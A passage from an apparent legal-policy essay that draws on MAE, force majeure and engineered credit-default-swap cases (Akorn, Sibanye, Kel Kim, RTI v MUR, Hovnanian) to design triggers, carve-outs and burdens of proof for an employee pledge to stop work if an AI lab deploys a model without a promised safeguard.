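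The English court in *BM Brazil v. Sibanye* (2024) had less English case law to follow. Sibanye, a mining company, had agreed in October 2021 to buy two Brazilian mines for about $1 billion. Before completion, one of the mines had a "geotechnical event", a ground movement. According to Macfarlanes' *Mining for precedent*, nobody was hurt and mining stopped for only a few hours. Sibanye called the event an MAE and terminated the agreement.

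The judge disagreed, and HSF Kramer's *Material adverse effect clause not triggered by geotechnical event at mine* (2024) reports that the sellers were entitled to damages. "Material" meant significant or substantial, so an effect could be more than trivial and still not count. There was no fixed threshold, but the judge used a 20% reduction in equity value as a reference point, close to the 21% in Akorn. The judge drew extensively on American cases, as Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out, so the similarity is not independent evidence that 20% is right. RPC's *Construing material adverse effect/material adverse change clauses* (2024) lists circumstances that mattered, including the size of the deal, the kind of assets and the length of the sale process.

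Judges are still working out how MAE clauses interact with the rest of a contract. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Materiality Scrape Meets the Absence of Changes Representation* (2026) discusses *JanCo v. ISS*, in which Delaware's Superior Court had to decide how to apply a "materiality scrape" to a statement qualified by the contract's MAE definition. Under a scrape, a court ignores words such as "material" when it checks whether a seller's statements were true. Read literally, a scrape could turn a statement that nothing disastrous has happened into a statement that nothing has changed. Pledge drafters can avoid this kind of problem by stating in only one place how serious a breach must be.

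### Why companies keep the wording vague

Lawyers could replace the vague standard with a number. For example, a clause might let the buyer leave if revenue falls by 25%, which an accountant could check quickly. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) argues that companies may be right to prefer the vague version, even though it leads to expensive lawsuits, because the expense itself can be useful.

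The argument assumes that the seller knows more about the company than the buyer does. When the buyer walks away, the seller must decide whether to sue. Courts make mistakes, but they are more likely to rule for the seller if the company is sound. Suppose the contract fixes the seller's damages at $100 million, and the seller has an 80% chance of winning if the company is sound and a 20% chance if it is damaged. The seller pays its own legal costs.

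| Cost of suing | Expected gain if the company is sound | Expected gain if it is damaged | Who sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $75 million | $15 million | Both |
| $30 million | $50 million | −$10 million | Only the seller of the sound company |
| $90 million | −$10 million | −$70 million | Neither |

At $30 million, the cost of a lawsuit separates the two kinds of seller. A buyer that expects the owner of a sound company to sue also has less reason to make a false claim in the first place. In general, if the chances of winning are *p* for a sound company and *q* for a damaged one, and *c* is the cost of suing for damages of *D*, the separation works when

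*q* < *c*/*D* < *p*

Here the cost of a dispute must be between 20% and 80% of the damages. Choi and Triantis point out that the parties can fix the damages in the contract and can lower the cost by choosing arbitration or limiting the exchange of documents.

A numerical trigger has no such filter, so it can produce both false positives and false negatives. If Tyson's contract had let it withdraw after a 50% fall in one quarter's operating earnings, Tyson could have abandoned a company that seemed to be recovering. Akorn's unreliable laboratory data might not have set off a revenue-based trigger for years.

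One objection to vague clauses is that they give a buyer who regrets the deal grounds to dispute it. Choi and Triantis accept that vague terms invite self-interested readings and cause disputes. Tyson raised its MAE argument only after it had terminated for other stated reasons. Even in Akorn, Vice Chancellor Laster acknowledged some evidence of buyer's remorse, though he concluded that events at Akorn justified it. A buyer may not need to win, because the threat of a long lawsuit can be enough to get a lower price. Choi and Triantis's theory shows that vagueness can be worth its cost under certain conditions, but not that the cost of real MAE lawsuits usually falls within the range where vagueness is useful.

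An employee pledge almost certainly does not meet these conditions. The filter depends on somebody who gains a large sum from a correct decision and will therefore pay to obtain it. A signatory who proves that a lab started using a model without S gains nothing and loses three months' pay. In the formula, *D* is negative, so the signatory would have no financial reason to bring a true claim even if the procedure were free. Any burden the procedure adds will discourage true complaints along with false ones, and the people most likely to persist are those who care about something other than pay.

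So pledge drafters have good reason to be precise, but an employer could stay just outside a precise definition, for instance by calling a company-wide rollout a "test". For terms that the other side could circumvent, *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (Thomas, 2023) suggests, as a compromise, using a vague term with precise illustrations. The example pledge could keep "starts using that model internally" and add that a trial by five engineers on a closed system does not count, while making the model available to an entire product team does. A panel would then decide the cases in between by asking which illustration they more closely resembled.

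### Evidence that a panel cannot compel

Laster could check testimony against what the witnesses had written at the time. An Akorn executive testified that Fresenius had told Akorn on a call not to investigate the letters, but documents from that month convinced Laster that the executive had misremembered. A pledge panel would have no power to demand the equivalent emails from a lab. If an engineer and a manager gave conflicting accounts with equal confidence, the panel might have no way to choose between them.

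Fresenius found most of Akorn's regulatory problems before there was a lawsuit, using a right of access in their merger agreement. The power to compel documents is therefore only part of the difference. Pledge signatories have no such agreement with their lab. If a lab were willing to grant a pledge panel only one thing, a similar right of access would be more valuable than a promise to answer questions, since Akorn's own account of its problems was misleading.

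Past inspections are a poor substitute for evidence of a company's current condition. Akorn cited its FDA record to argue that it had no serious problem, but its own expert agreed that a company can pass an inspection with no issues and still have significant problems that come to light later. An outside evaluator's clean report from March is likewise weak evidence that a lab had S in place in June.

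The budget would also limit how closely a panel could imitate a trial. The $96,000 suggested earlier would buy a total of 120 hours from three retired judges. If each exhibit in Akorn took four minutes to read, one judge would need 126 hours to read them all. The panel therefore has to start with a much narrower question, which the three-line checklist of use, requirement and absence provides.

### Lasting harm and sudden danger

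A test measured in years suits lost earnings, because a company's value depends on what it will earn over many years. But a dangerous model can do its damage in an afternoon. Suppose a lab gives staff a model on 1 March without the safeguard that stops it from reaching the open internet, and adds the safeguard on 22 March. Under the IBP standard, this is a short-term hiccup, even though the model could have escaped at any time during those three weeks.

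The forward-looking words in the MAE clause don't solve this. One commentator whom Laster cites thinks something "would reasonably be expected" only if it is more likely than not. But many safeguards in labs' frameworks exist to prevent disasters that are unlikely on any particular day. If a missing safeguard creates a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion, the average loss is $100 million, yet nobody would reasonably expect the accident. If a pledge required expected harm in this sense, almost none of the breaches its signatories cared about would trigger it.

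The example pledge avoids the problem by not requiring any harm. That makes it simple to apply, but two hundred people might have to stop work for three months because one engineer opened a model an hour before a filter went live. Drafters who want a threshold should base it on exposure, which the panel can measure, rather than on predicted harm. For example, the trigger could require that more than 50 employees had access, or that anyone had access for more than 48 hours. These numbers would be arbitrary, and a lab could stay just under them. For the most dangerous capabilities, no minimum would be better.

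### Carve-outs and burdens without a court

Drafters can copy the structure of an MAE clause for free, since it is only wording. A carve-out might cover a security emergency. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in software that every lab uses, and one lab starts using its new model a week early to repair its systems. Some signatories would think that a stoppage over this was absurd. The pledge could say:

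> An early start does not count if the lab needed the model to respond to a security emergency affecting several labs, except to the extent that the lab gave the model to more people, or for longer, than the emergency required.

The second half serves the same purpose as the disproportionate-effect exception. Merger contracts compare a company with the rest of its industry, but that test would be weak here because there are so few frontier labs. In Bardy, there was only one comparable company, and it had suffered the same harm, so the exception was useless. Similarly, if the only comparable lab had also been careless, a comparison would excuse both.

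The drafters also need to decide how general the wording should be. A lab that was late with S might argue that the whole industry was finding such safeguards difficult, much as Akorn cited industry headwinds. "Security emergency" is narrow enough to rule out that argument, but "circumstances beyond the lab's control" is not. The hotel case shows the risk of catch-all words, since the court read "calamities" to include something the parties had not named.

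Laster's preferred division of the burden of proof suits a pledge well. Whoever claims that the trigger has occurred would have to prove the three lines on the checklist. Anyone relying on the emergency carve-out would then have to prove that there was an emergency and that the lab needed the model to deal with it. The second burden would then fall on the side more likely to have the records. If the lab stays silent, the carve-out fails and the stoppage goes ahead. This is harsher than treating silence about the basic facts as "not proven", but by this stage someone has already shown that the lab broke its own rule.

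The pledge can also set how strong the proof must be. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, observed that commercial parties already allocate burdens and standards of proof in their contracts, and argued that doing so can make vague terms cheaper to use. The right standard depends on the costs of the two errors. If *F* is the cost of a false trigger and *M* the cost of a missed one, a panel that wants to keep the average cost of its mistakes as low as possible should find that the trigger has occurred when the probability is greater than

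*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Two hundred signatories who each lose $100,000 in pay lose $20 million in total. If a missed trigger would also cost $20 million on average, the panel needs a probability above 50% that the trigger has occurred, which is the ordinary civil standard. If a missed trigger would cost $80 million, the threshold falls to 20%.

Nobody can estimate *M* with much confidence, and few employees would sign a pledge that could require them to stop work on a one-in-five chance that the trigger had occurred. "More likely than not" is therefore a sensible standard for the facts. Signatories who worry more about missed triggers can change the condition instead, for example by requiring S to be in place a week before anyone uses the model. They would then know exactly what they had agreed to, and the panel would not have to decide how much doubt was acceptable while employees waited for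 its ruling.

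## Causation and avoidability in force majeure disputes

A lab that relied on the pledge's security-emergency carve-out would be admitting that it broke its own rule and blaming something outside the company. Suppliers, shipowners and tenants argue much the same when they invoke a force majeure clause. If they gave notice in time, a tribunal has five things to decide:

1. Does the clause cover the event?
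2. Was the event outside the party's control?
3. Did it prevent the party from performing?
4. Could the party have avoided the result with reasonable efforts?
5. How long does the excuse last?

The party seeking to be excused must prove that it meets every element of the clause, according to *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

### Which events count

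In 1980 Kel Kim leased an empty supermarket in Clifton Park, New York, and opened a roller-skating rink. The lease required the company to carry $1 million of liability insurance. In January 1986 the policy expired during an insurance crisis, and Kel Kim said no insurer would sell more than $500,000 of coverage to any skating rink. The landlord told the company to fix the problem within 30 days or leave.

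In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals held that a lease's force majeure clause did not excuse the tenant, Kel Kim, for its lack of insurance, so Kel Kim lost the lease. The clause excused delays caused by labor disputes, shortages of materials, utility failures, restrictive laws, riots, war, bad weather and "other similar causes beyond the control of such party". It did not mention insurance, and the court read the general words at the end to cover only events of the same kind as those listed. The listed events interrupt daily business on the premises, while the insurance protected the landlord's separate financial interests.

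General wording helped the auction house Phillips more. Phillips had guaranteed a dealer, JN Contemporary Art, at least $5 million for a Rudolf Stingel painting to be offered at its May 2020 auction in New York. It could terminate the agreement if it postponed the auction because of "circumstances beyond our or your reasonable control, including, without limitation", natural disaster, war, terrorist attack and several other events. Phillips postponed the auction when the pandemic came, and then terminated the agreement.

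In *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), JN argued that the pandemic might not be a *natural* disaster and wanted evidence on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The Second Circuit avoided that inquiry by holding that the general phrase in the force majeure clause covered the pandemic and the state's shutdown orders. The court considered this consistent with *Kel Kim* because the pandemic, like the listed events, caused large-scale disruption to society. The wording also helped Phillips, because the general phrase came first and the examples expressly did not limit it, while the lease in *Kel Kim* covered only "similar" causes.

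Both cases applied New York law, which reads these clauses narrowly. Quinn Emanuel points out that Delaware courts have been more willing to enforce broad, general wording in contracts between experienced companies. A pledge that relied on a phrase such as "events beyond the lab's control" could therefore mean different things depending on which law the panel applied.

### Control and timing

An event listed in a force majeure clause may still not qualify if it was within the party's control. *Certainty in the unforeseen*, by Speed and Lanzkron, reproduces a shipping clause that required the event to be outside the party's immediate control, to prevent or delay the loading or unloading of cargo, and to result from a listed cause such as war, a strike or a government regulation.

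The order of events often shows who was in control. Phillips announced its postponement on 14 March 2020, two days before the executive order on which it later relied. JN argued that the postponement was a free choice that needed JN's consent. The court disagreed because restrictions had been tightening since 7 March and a May auction would have been illegal anyway.

In *NextEra v. Macquarie* (2025), which Quinn Emanuel describes, a gas seller blamed its failure to deliver on government orders issued during a winter storm. The seller had moved the buyer down its delivery list hours before the orders came, and the court held that the orders had not caused the failure. Those few hours mattered more than Phillips' two days because the gas was due immediately, while the auction was two months away.

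### Prevention short of impossibility

The same storm, Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, led to a long argument over the word "prevent". Pioneer Natural Resources had promised MIECO, an energy trading firm, a fixed amount of gas each day at a hub on the Arizona–California border. The storm disrupted production in west Texas, and Pioneer delivered nothing for four days. MIECO bought replacement gas for about $9 million more than the contract price. It argued that the storm had not prevented delivery, because Pioneer could also have bought gas at the hub.

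In *Mieco, L.L.C. v. Pioneer Natural Resources USA, Incorporated* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that an event can prevent performance without making it literally impossible. The clause also required that the seller be unable to overcome the event by due diligence. That requirement would be pointless if "prevent" meant "make impossible", as the buyer, MIECO, argued, because diligence cannot overcome an impossibility. The common law also excuses impossible performance, so the clause would have added nothing on MIECO's reading.

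That did not settle whether the storm excused Pioneer. The trial judge had made no findings on whether the storm prevented delivery or whether Pioneer had tried hard enough, and the appeals court sent the case back to decide both questions.

Copeman and Mendoza write in *‘A board-level issue’* that extra expense alone is almost never enough to excuse non-performance under English law, though a clause can set a lower bar by covering events that "hinder" or "delay" performance.

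### A party that would have failed anyway

On 5 November 2015 a dam burst at an iron ore mine in Brazil, killing people and stopping production. Limbungan, a Malaysian company, had agreed to supply cargoes of iron ore pellets for Classic Maritime's ships to carry to Malaysia. After the dam burst, it could not supply five of the cargoes. Its contract excused a failure to supply "resulting from" various causes, including accidents at the mine, if they "directly affect" performance.

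In *Classic Maritime Inc v Limbungan Makmur Sdn Bhd* (2019), the English Court of Appeal refused to excuse Limbungan for missing five shipments after a dam burst, because a failure does not "result from" an accident that made no difference to it. Demand at the Malaysian steel mills had already collapsed, and Limbungan had missed two shipments before the burst. The trial judge found that it would probably have missed the other five even if the dam had not burst. The parties had agreed that the loss on those five was about $19.9 million, and Quadrant Chambers, a set of barristers, reports that the shipowner was entitled to substantial damages.

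Limbungan relied on *Bremer v Vanden Avenne*, in which soya bean sellers facing an export ban did not have to prove they had goods ready to ship. The court distinguished that case because the clause in *Bremer* cancelled the contract automatically once the ban took effect, while Limbungan's clause only protected the company from paying damages for a breach.

| | Would have performed without the event | Would have failed anyway |
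|---|---|---|
| Clause that cancels future duties (*Bremer*) | Excused | Excused |
| Clause that excuses a past breach (*Classic Maritime*) | Excused | Not excused |

The outcome still depends on the wording of each clause, but the court gave a practical reason for the difference. When an event ends future duties, both sides need to know at once where they stand, so a simple test is better than an investigation of "matters known only to one party". After the time for performance has passed, there is less urgency, and a tribunal can ask what would have happened without the event.

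### Reasonable efforts and substitute performance

MUR, a shipowner, had agreed to carry monthly cargoes of bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which would pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the US government imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which made late dollar payments highly likely. MUR invoked force majeure and suspended the shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros, which MUR's bank could convert into dollars, and to cover any resulting loss, but MUR refused.

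In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the force majeure clause applied only if the problem could not "be overcome by reasonable endeavors from the Party affected". Arbitrators ruled for RTI and the High Court for MUR. A majority of the Court of Appeal then ruled for RTI because payment in euros would have achieved the same result without harming MUR. The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for MUR, holding that reasonable endeavours do not include accepting something different from what the parties agreed, unless the contract clearly provides otherwise.

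The court reasoned that the effort is meant to keep the contract running as written, and this contract required dollars. A party is free to refuse a different bargain, and courts require clear words before finding that it has given up a valuable right. The justices also wanted businesses to be able to predict the answer, and RTI's approach would require a tribunal to investigate whether each proposed substitute was harmless and just as good. The rule can still seem harsh, since it let MUR suspend a contract over a problem that RTI had offered to solve at its own expense.

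Similar reasoning helped Phillips in New York. Although Phillips ran an auction remotely in July 2020, the Second Circuit ruled that it did not have to sell JN's painting at a later date or in another format. The court also refused to consider whether Phillips had used the pandemic as a pretext, because a party may exercise a genuine contractual right for any reason.

Courts still disagree about how much effort a gas seller must make. Reed Smith reports that in October 2025 the judge who reheard MIECO's case against Pioneer found that the storm had prevented delivery and that Pioneer had been diligent in preparing its equipment for winter and working to restore production. An expert testified that, by industry custom, nobody expects a producer that has lost its own supply to buy gas on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price for immediate delivery. Such purchases would push prices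 even higher. MIECO had also negotiated a duty to buy replacement gas in other contracts, but not in this one.

The Business Court of Texas had reached a similar result a day earlier in *Marathon Oil v. Mercuria Energy America* (2025), partly because the parties had agreed in their contract that the seller did not have to look for alternative gas.

A third seller, Targa, produced no gas of its own and had bought about 29% of what it needed for the contract from companies outside its group. The Fifth Circuit first held that Targa had to keep buying from its usual sources during the storm, within reason. The industry objected, and in July 2026 the court withdrew that part of its opinion. In *MIECO L.L.C. v. Targa Gas Marketing L.L.C* (2026), it asked the Texas Supreme Court whether such a seller must enter the spot market and, if so, how to define "reasonable efforts". The Texas Supreme Court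 accepted the question in *Orders Pronounced August 7, 2026* (2026) and scheduled argument for 2 December. More than five years after a six-day failure to deliver, it was still unsettled what "reasonable efforts" had required. A pledge meant to start a three-month stoppage should name the expected steps rather than rely on that phrase.

### How long the excuse lasts

The clause in Kel Kim's lease excused performance only "for the period of the delay", and two dissenting judges in the court below would have applied that limit. Mikoll's dissent in *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc* would have excused Kel Kim, the tenant, from the full insurance requirement only while it could not buy the cover. Kel Kim obtained that cover by August 1987, so on this view the landlord would have gone without full protection for about 19 months and Kel Kim would have kept the lease on its rink.

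Other clauses excuse performance for longer or shorter periods. Phillips' clause ended the whole agreement as soon as Phillips exercised it, even though auctions resumed within weeks. Under Targa's contract, a seller loses its protection if it does not fix the problem and resume deliveries "with reasonable dispatch". If a contract lists an event without specifying its effect, a tribunal has to decide whether the event suspends the obligation or ends it permanently.

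### Claims over late data centres

Lawyers expect the next large group of these disputes to come from the AI industry's own construction projects. In September, WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* (2026) reported that claims were starting to appear. At a site in Huntsville, Alabama, a company low in the chain of subcontractors alleged that late structural steel had disrupted its work and raised its costs. The court dismissed the company's claims for the value of its work against the owners and the main contractor, but WilmerHale reports no ruling on who caused the delay.

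In London, a digital infrastructure company has sued a developer for about $15.5 million, alleging that the developer failed to build a data centre in Nigeria on time and left subcontractors unpaid (Beaver, 2026, *Developer Sued For $15M Over Botched Nigerian Data Center*). Neither case is known to involve a force majeure defence, and no court appears to have ruled on force majeure in an AI data centre dispute yet.

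Quinn Emanuel gives the example of a contractor that was already 60 days behind on electrical work when a new tariff took effect. As in *Classic Maritime*, the contractor would struggle to blame the whole delay on the tariff. A company that signs now will find it hard to call a shortage of memory chips unforeseen. Local bans on construction are another risk. In *The unique schedule risk of government action in data center construction*, Kilpatrick advises writing delay clauses broadly enough to give contractors extra time and money when a ban is proposed or adopted.

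### When a lab says it had no choice

Suppose safeguard S needs dedicated monitoring servers and the supplier delivers them two months late. The cause of the delay might excuse the supplier, but it would not excuse a lab that started using the model anyway. The lab's rule is not to use the model until S is in place, and the lab can always comply by waiting. The pledge's list of excusing events should therefore cover only events that force the lab to *use* the model, not late suppliers, staff shortages or technical trouble.

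A government order could do that. Suppose that on 1 March an agency orders a lab to run its new model immediately to find flaws in the software that controls the power grid, but S will not be ready until April. A panel should check that the order was binding, since a lab can refuse a request. It should then compare dates. If staff had started using the model on 27 February, the order came too late to have caused them to start.

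The panel should also ask for the lab's earlier launch plans. If a memo from February shows that managers had already decided to start on 1 March without S, the order made no difference, and the lab is in the same position as Limbungan. The panel has time for this question because it is judging a past event. It should also ask whether an older model with its safeguards in place could have done the ordered work. Even a valid excuse should cover only that work, and only until the lab can install S or the order lapses.

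An attack on one lab is a harder case. The carve-out suggested earlier covers emergencies "affecting several labs", so a lab could not rely on it to use its new model to expel intruders from its own network. General wording might not help either, if a panel followed the Second Circuit and looked for disruption to society at large. It seems wrong to punish a lab for defending itself, but a lab can easily exaggerate an attack that nobody else can see. The pledge could let only the lab's security team use the model, for up to seven days, and require an outside evaluator to confirm that the attack happened.

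A lab might instead say that it lacked S but had another safeguard, T, that worked equally well. This is close to the argument about euros. The comparison is loose, because MUR was the party claiming the excuse, but the Supreme Court's concern about certainty also applies here. A panel that accepted T would have to decide whether two technical systems gave equal protection, possibly without access to either. A simpler rule would accept a substitute only if the lab's framework named it before the lab started using the model. Under that rule, though, two hundred people might stop work over a lab that had installed something better than S.

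The lab should have to prove all of this, as with the emergency carve-out. If it will not take part, the lawyer the fund pays to argue "no" can use public information, and the exception fails if that information is not enough to prove it.

### When a signatory says they cannot stop

The example pledge asks signatories only to stop certain work, and almost nothing can prevent a person from stopping. A signatory in hospital is already keeping the promise, and so is one whom the lab has dismissed, at least until they start another job. An engineer on an H-1B visa can also refuse capabilities work and offer to do safety research instead.

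The visa does make refusal riskier, because the lab may respond by dismissing the engineer. But a court would probably treat that risk as added hardship that the engineer knew about when signing. Drafters who want to protect people in this position have to write the protection into the pledge, because ordinary force majeure reasoning will not provide it.

A dismissed visa holder has 60 days to find a new sponsor, but the pledge forbids capabilities work for three months, so it would rule out many of the most likely employers for all 60 days. The pledge should therefore release dismissed visa holders to take any job. It should not release everyone who is dismissed, because a rival lab could then hire most of the team in the second week and put it back to work on capabilities.

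Some drafters may want to let visa holders keep working from the start, which would be kinder but would shrink the stoppage. If 60 of 200 signatories hold such visas, only 140 people would stop. Signatories should have to claim this exemption when they sign, so that the published tally can show in advance how many people have signed and how many would stop. An exempt signatory might offer to donate three months' pay instead. By the reasoning in *RTI v MUR*, nobody could demand that substitute or be made to accept it unless the pledge provided for it.

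Illness matters more in a pledge that requires a positive act, such as resigning or joining a walkout. The signatory should be able to postpone the act until they recover. For a promise to stop work, the drafters need to decide whether sick leave counts towards the three months. If it doesn't, someone who is ill for two months will be away for five. It would be fairer to count it, since the lab loses the person's work either way. A signatory who is having medical treatment and would lose health insurance along with the job also has a good claim to an exemption, but again only if the pledge lists it.

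| Claimed excuse | Should the pledge list it? | What the claimant must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab: binding government order | Yes | The order came first, no safer model would do, and the lab had not already planned to start without S | Until S can be installed or the order lapses |
| Lab: attack or security emergency | Yes | The lab needed the model, and limited who used it | Until the emergency ends, or seven days for an attack on one lab |
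| Lab: late supplier or technical trouble | No | – | – |
| Signatory: dismissal while on a work visa | Yes, to take another job | Visa document and dismissal letter | The rest of the three months |
| Signatory: illness | Yes, for positive acts | Doctor's note | Until recovery |
| Signatory: treatment that depends on job-based insurance | Yes, if the drafters want it | Doctor's note and proof of insurance | Until treatment ends or other cover starts |
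| Signatory: lost pay or equity | No | – | – |

Signatories should have to prove their own excuses, but with much less evidence than a lab must provide. They need to know immediately whether they must stop work, and the Court of Appeal favoured a simple test for that situation. The one or two documents listed in the table should be enough. The panel should not ask whether a sick signatory would have joined the walkout if healthy, or whether someone with a valid visa exemption was also glad to keep their shares. The fund's lawyer could check the documents in confidence and tell the panel only whether the excuse applies, so that no signatory has to describe an illness to colleagues.

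## Events that an interested party can cause, delay or declare

A supplier that claims force majeure has to show that the event was outside its control. Until 2020 the standard credit default swap had no similar rule. If a company missed a large enough payment, the swap paid out, even if the buyer of protection had persuaded the company to miss it. Replacing the banks on the Determinations Committee with retired judges would not have prevented this, because the judges would have had to apply the same definition.

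### Codere's late interest payment

Codere, a Spanish company, ran betting parlours and race tracks in eight countries. In 2013 it was trying to restructure about €1 billion of debt after several quarters of losses, according to Kramer Levin's *Nonconventional CDS Credit Events Part 2*. GSO Capital Partners, part of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought some of Codere's debt and also swaps that would pay if Codere defaulted.

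In June, GSO and a hedge fund took over a €100 million loan to Codere from a group of banks and added a condition. Codere would have to repay the loan early if it paid its August bond interest on time (Quartz, *In the upside-down world of derivatives, you can make more by loaning*). Codere let the grace period run out before paying. *Blackstone Unit Wins in No-Lose Codere Trade* (Ruhle, Childs and Miecamp, 2013) reports that the delay was two days and that GSO held €25 million to €30 million of swaps.

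The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Codere Finance (Luxembourg) S.A* (2013) records that on 18 September the committee members considered the company's own press release about the missed interest and agreed that a failure to pay had occurred three days earlier. The decision was easy, and the members did not need to ask why Codere had paid late.

*Blackstone responds to Jon Stewart* (Primack, 2013) puts GSO's profit at upwards of $18.7 million and reports Blackstone's defence. Blackstone argued that Codere needed the holders of 75% of its bonds to approve the restructuring. Many of them also held swaps and stood to make more from a default than from full repayment, so they had little reason to approve a plan that avoided default. Without their approval, Codere would probably have gone bankrupt, and the swaps would have paid anyway. On this account, GSO changed only the date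 of the default and kept the company in business.

But who pays can depend on the date, as it could in the Ardagh case. Blackstone's spokesman acknowledged that some parties lost money, and described them as hedge funds betting on when Codere would default. That defence is plausible, though it comes from the firm that profited. Primack thought Blackstone could perhaps have worked harder to get the bondholders to negotiate.

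### Hovnanian's promise to default

Four years later GSO tried something bolder with Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York describes in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018). Hovnanian needed to refinance notes due in 2019 and had struggled to find a lender. In February 2017 Ryan Mollett, a senior managing director at GSO, began planning a deal inspired by an intentional default at another company, iHeart. He studied Hovnanian's debt agreements to see whether it could miss a payment large enough to trigger the swaps but too small to put the rest of its debt in default.

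Hovnanian announced the deal on 28 December 2017. It had four connected parts:

- GSO would lend to Hovnanian at below-market rates.
- A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's existing notes.
- On 1 May 2018 Hovnanian would withhold $1.04 million of interest from that subsidiary while paying all the other noteholders. The swaps required a missed payment of at least $1 million.
- Hovnanian would issue new notes that paid only 5% and ran until 2040. They would trade at a low price, which would increase the payout, because a swap auction typically uses the borrower's cheapest debt.

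GSO held $333 million of protection, according to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018). Analysts cited in Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint* (2018) thought the new notes would trade at no more than 50 cents on the dollar. At 50 cents, GSO would have collected about $166 million because Hovnanian had failed to pay $1.04 million to its own subsidiary.

Solus, a fund that had sold $260.5 million of protection, called the cheap loans a bribe. But Solus had also offered Hovnanian below-market financing, on terms that would put Hovnanian in default to Solus if any missed payment triggered the swaps. Each fund was offering cheap financing to get the outcome that suited its swap position. Hovnanian, which had no swaps, decided that GSO's terms were better for its shareholders.

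In January 2018, the judge declined to block the deal because Solus had not shown it would suffer harm that money could not repair. Three months later, staff at the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, warned in the *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such defaults "may constitute market manipulation". Hovnanian missed the May payment as planned, which started a 30-day grace period.

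The funds then settled. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (30 May 2018) reported that Hovnanian had paid the interest and would keep its cheap financing, and that Solus had agreed to drop its lawsuit. Goldman Sachs, another seller of protection, had got rid of most of its position earlier in May. GSO took on a large part of that position, which presumably reduced what GSO stood to gain from a default. Because Hovnanian had paid within the grace period, the DC had no credit event to consider.

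The swap's wording did not prevent the plan, and the law probably would not have either. Fletcher (2019) argued in *Engineered Credit Default Swaps* that these deals are unlikely to break existing manipulation rules, because they involve no fraud and the parties usually disclose the terms. Fletcher also concluded that the general duty of good faith in contracts does not invalidate them.

### Asking why the company did not pay

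ISDA instead amended the definition in 2019 so that a missed payment counts only if it results from, or results in, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) reports that the change took effect on 27 January 2020 for swaps on companies, and that more than 1,300 market participants had agreed to apply it to their existing contracts.

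The draft guidance that ISDA (2019) published that March listed facts that count for or against a credit event, none of them decisive on its own. It counts against a credit event if the company had enough cash to pay, if only its affiliates went unpaid, or if an essential purpose of the arrangement was to produce a swap payout. It counts in favour if the company had already announced that it was in distress or had hired restructuring advisers.

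The draft also made an exception for real rescues. If a company would probably go bankrupt without a restructuring, and it misses a payment to win over creditors who hold swaps, the DC should generally treat the rescue as the purpose of the missed payment. Blackstone described Codere in much the same way. The new test didn't apply to either default, but the draft suggests how a DC might have applied it to them.

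| | Codere | Hovnanian |
|---|---|---|
| Who went unpaid | Ordinary bondholders | Its own subsidiary |
| Could it have paid? | Possibly, since it paid two days late | Yes, the court found |
| Purpose of the missed payment | Disputed: a swap payout or a rescue | A swap payout |
| Likely answer under the draft | A credit event, if the rescue was real | No credit event |

Critics objected that the amendment added a judgment to a simple test. Shearman & Sterling's *ISDA Proposes Amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* (2019) pointed out that somebody would now have to make a "subjective determination". Robert Pickel, a former chief executive of ISDA, had testified for Solus that the market needs a bright-line rule and that banning engineered defaults would require an inquiry into a company's intent. Anyone can check whether $1 million arrived on 1 May, but if it did not, perhaps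 only a few executives know why.

ISDA conceded that nobody can observe the cause of a default directly. It replied that some uncertainty is useful because it makes engineered defaults less profitable. Suppose a fund must give a company cheap loans worth *c* to obtain a default that would pay the fund *B* if it counted. The fund gains on average only if the probability that the default counts is greater than

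*c* / *B*

If the loans cost the fund $50 million and the payout would be $166 million, the fund breaks even at a 30% chance of being paid. A Determinations Committee could therefore make the deal unprofitable without catching every engineered default.

Uncertainty also hurts buyers whose borrowers really have run out of money. The draft dealt with this by letting the DC presume that the deterioration test is met unless information suggests otherwise, so the DC would hardly need to consider the test in an ordinary default. I think this answers most of the objection, though not in a case like Codere, where the same missed payment can be part of both a rescue and a trade.

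The amendment has another, larger gap. Fletcher thought ISDA's proposal too narrow because traders can also profit by preventing a default or cancelling its effect. In an example from Bloomberg, traders believed that a hedge fund had designed a loan to McClatchy, a newspaper company, to benefit people betting that the parent company would keep paying its debts. A test of why a company failed to pay cannot catch such a deal.

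A pledge could use a purpose test with the same presumption. Suppose an engineer who has signed the example pledge is responsible for switching on safeguard S, and leaves it off so that everyone will have to stop work. The managers believe that S is running. It would be unfair to treat this as the lab's decision to break its own rule, so the pledge could say:

> The absence of S does not count if a signatory caused it in order to start the stoppage, unless the lab knew that S was missing and used the model anyway.

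The panel would presume that nobody had done this unless there was evidence otherwise. Without the presumption, a lab could answer every allegation by demanding an investigation of the employees who made it. A similar sentence could require the panel, in the opposite case, to disregard any arrangement made mainly to keep a real breach from counting.

### The prevention doctrine

ISDA's test cancels an engineered event for everybody, including buyers who had nothing to do with it. The prevention doctrine, an older remedy in contract law, works against one party. It stops a party from relying on a condition's failure if that party's wrongful conduct contributed to it.

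This rule worked against the private equity firm Kohlberg after it agreed to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations, for $550 million. In most purchases with borrowed money, the seller can force the buyer to complete only if the lenders are ready to provide the loan, an arrangement that Salerno, Cooper and colleagues (2021) call near-universal. When the pandemic hit DecoPac's sales, Kohlberg tried to withdraw. The loan was not available, and Kohlberg argued that the court therefore could not order it to buy the company.

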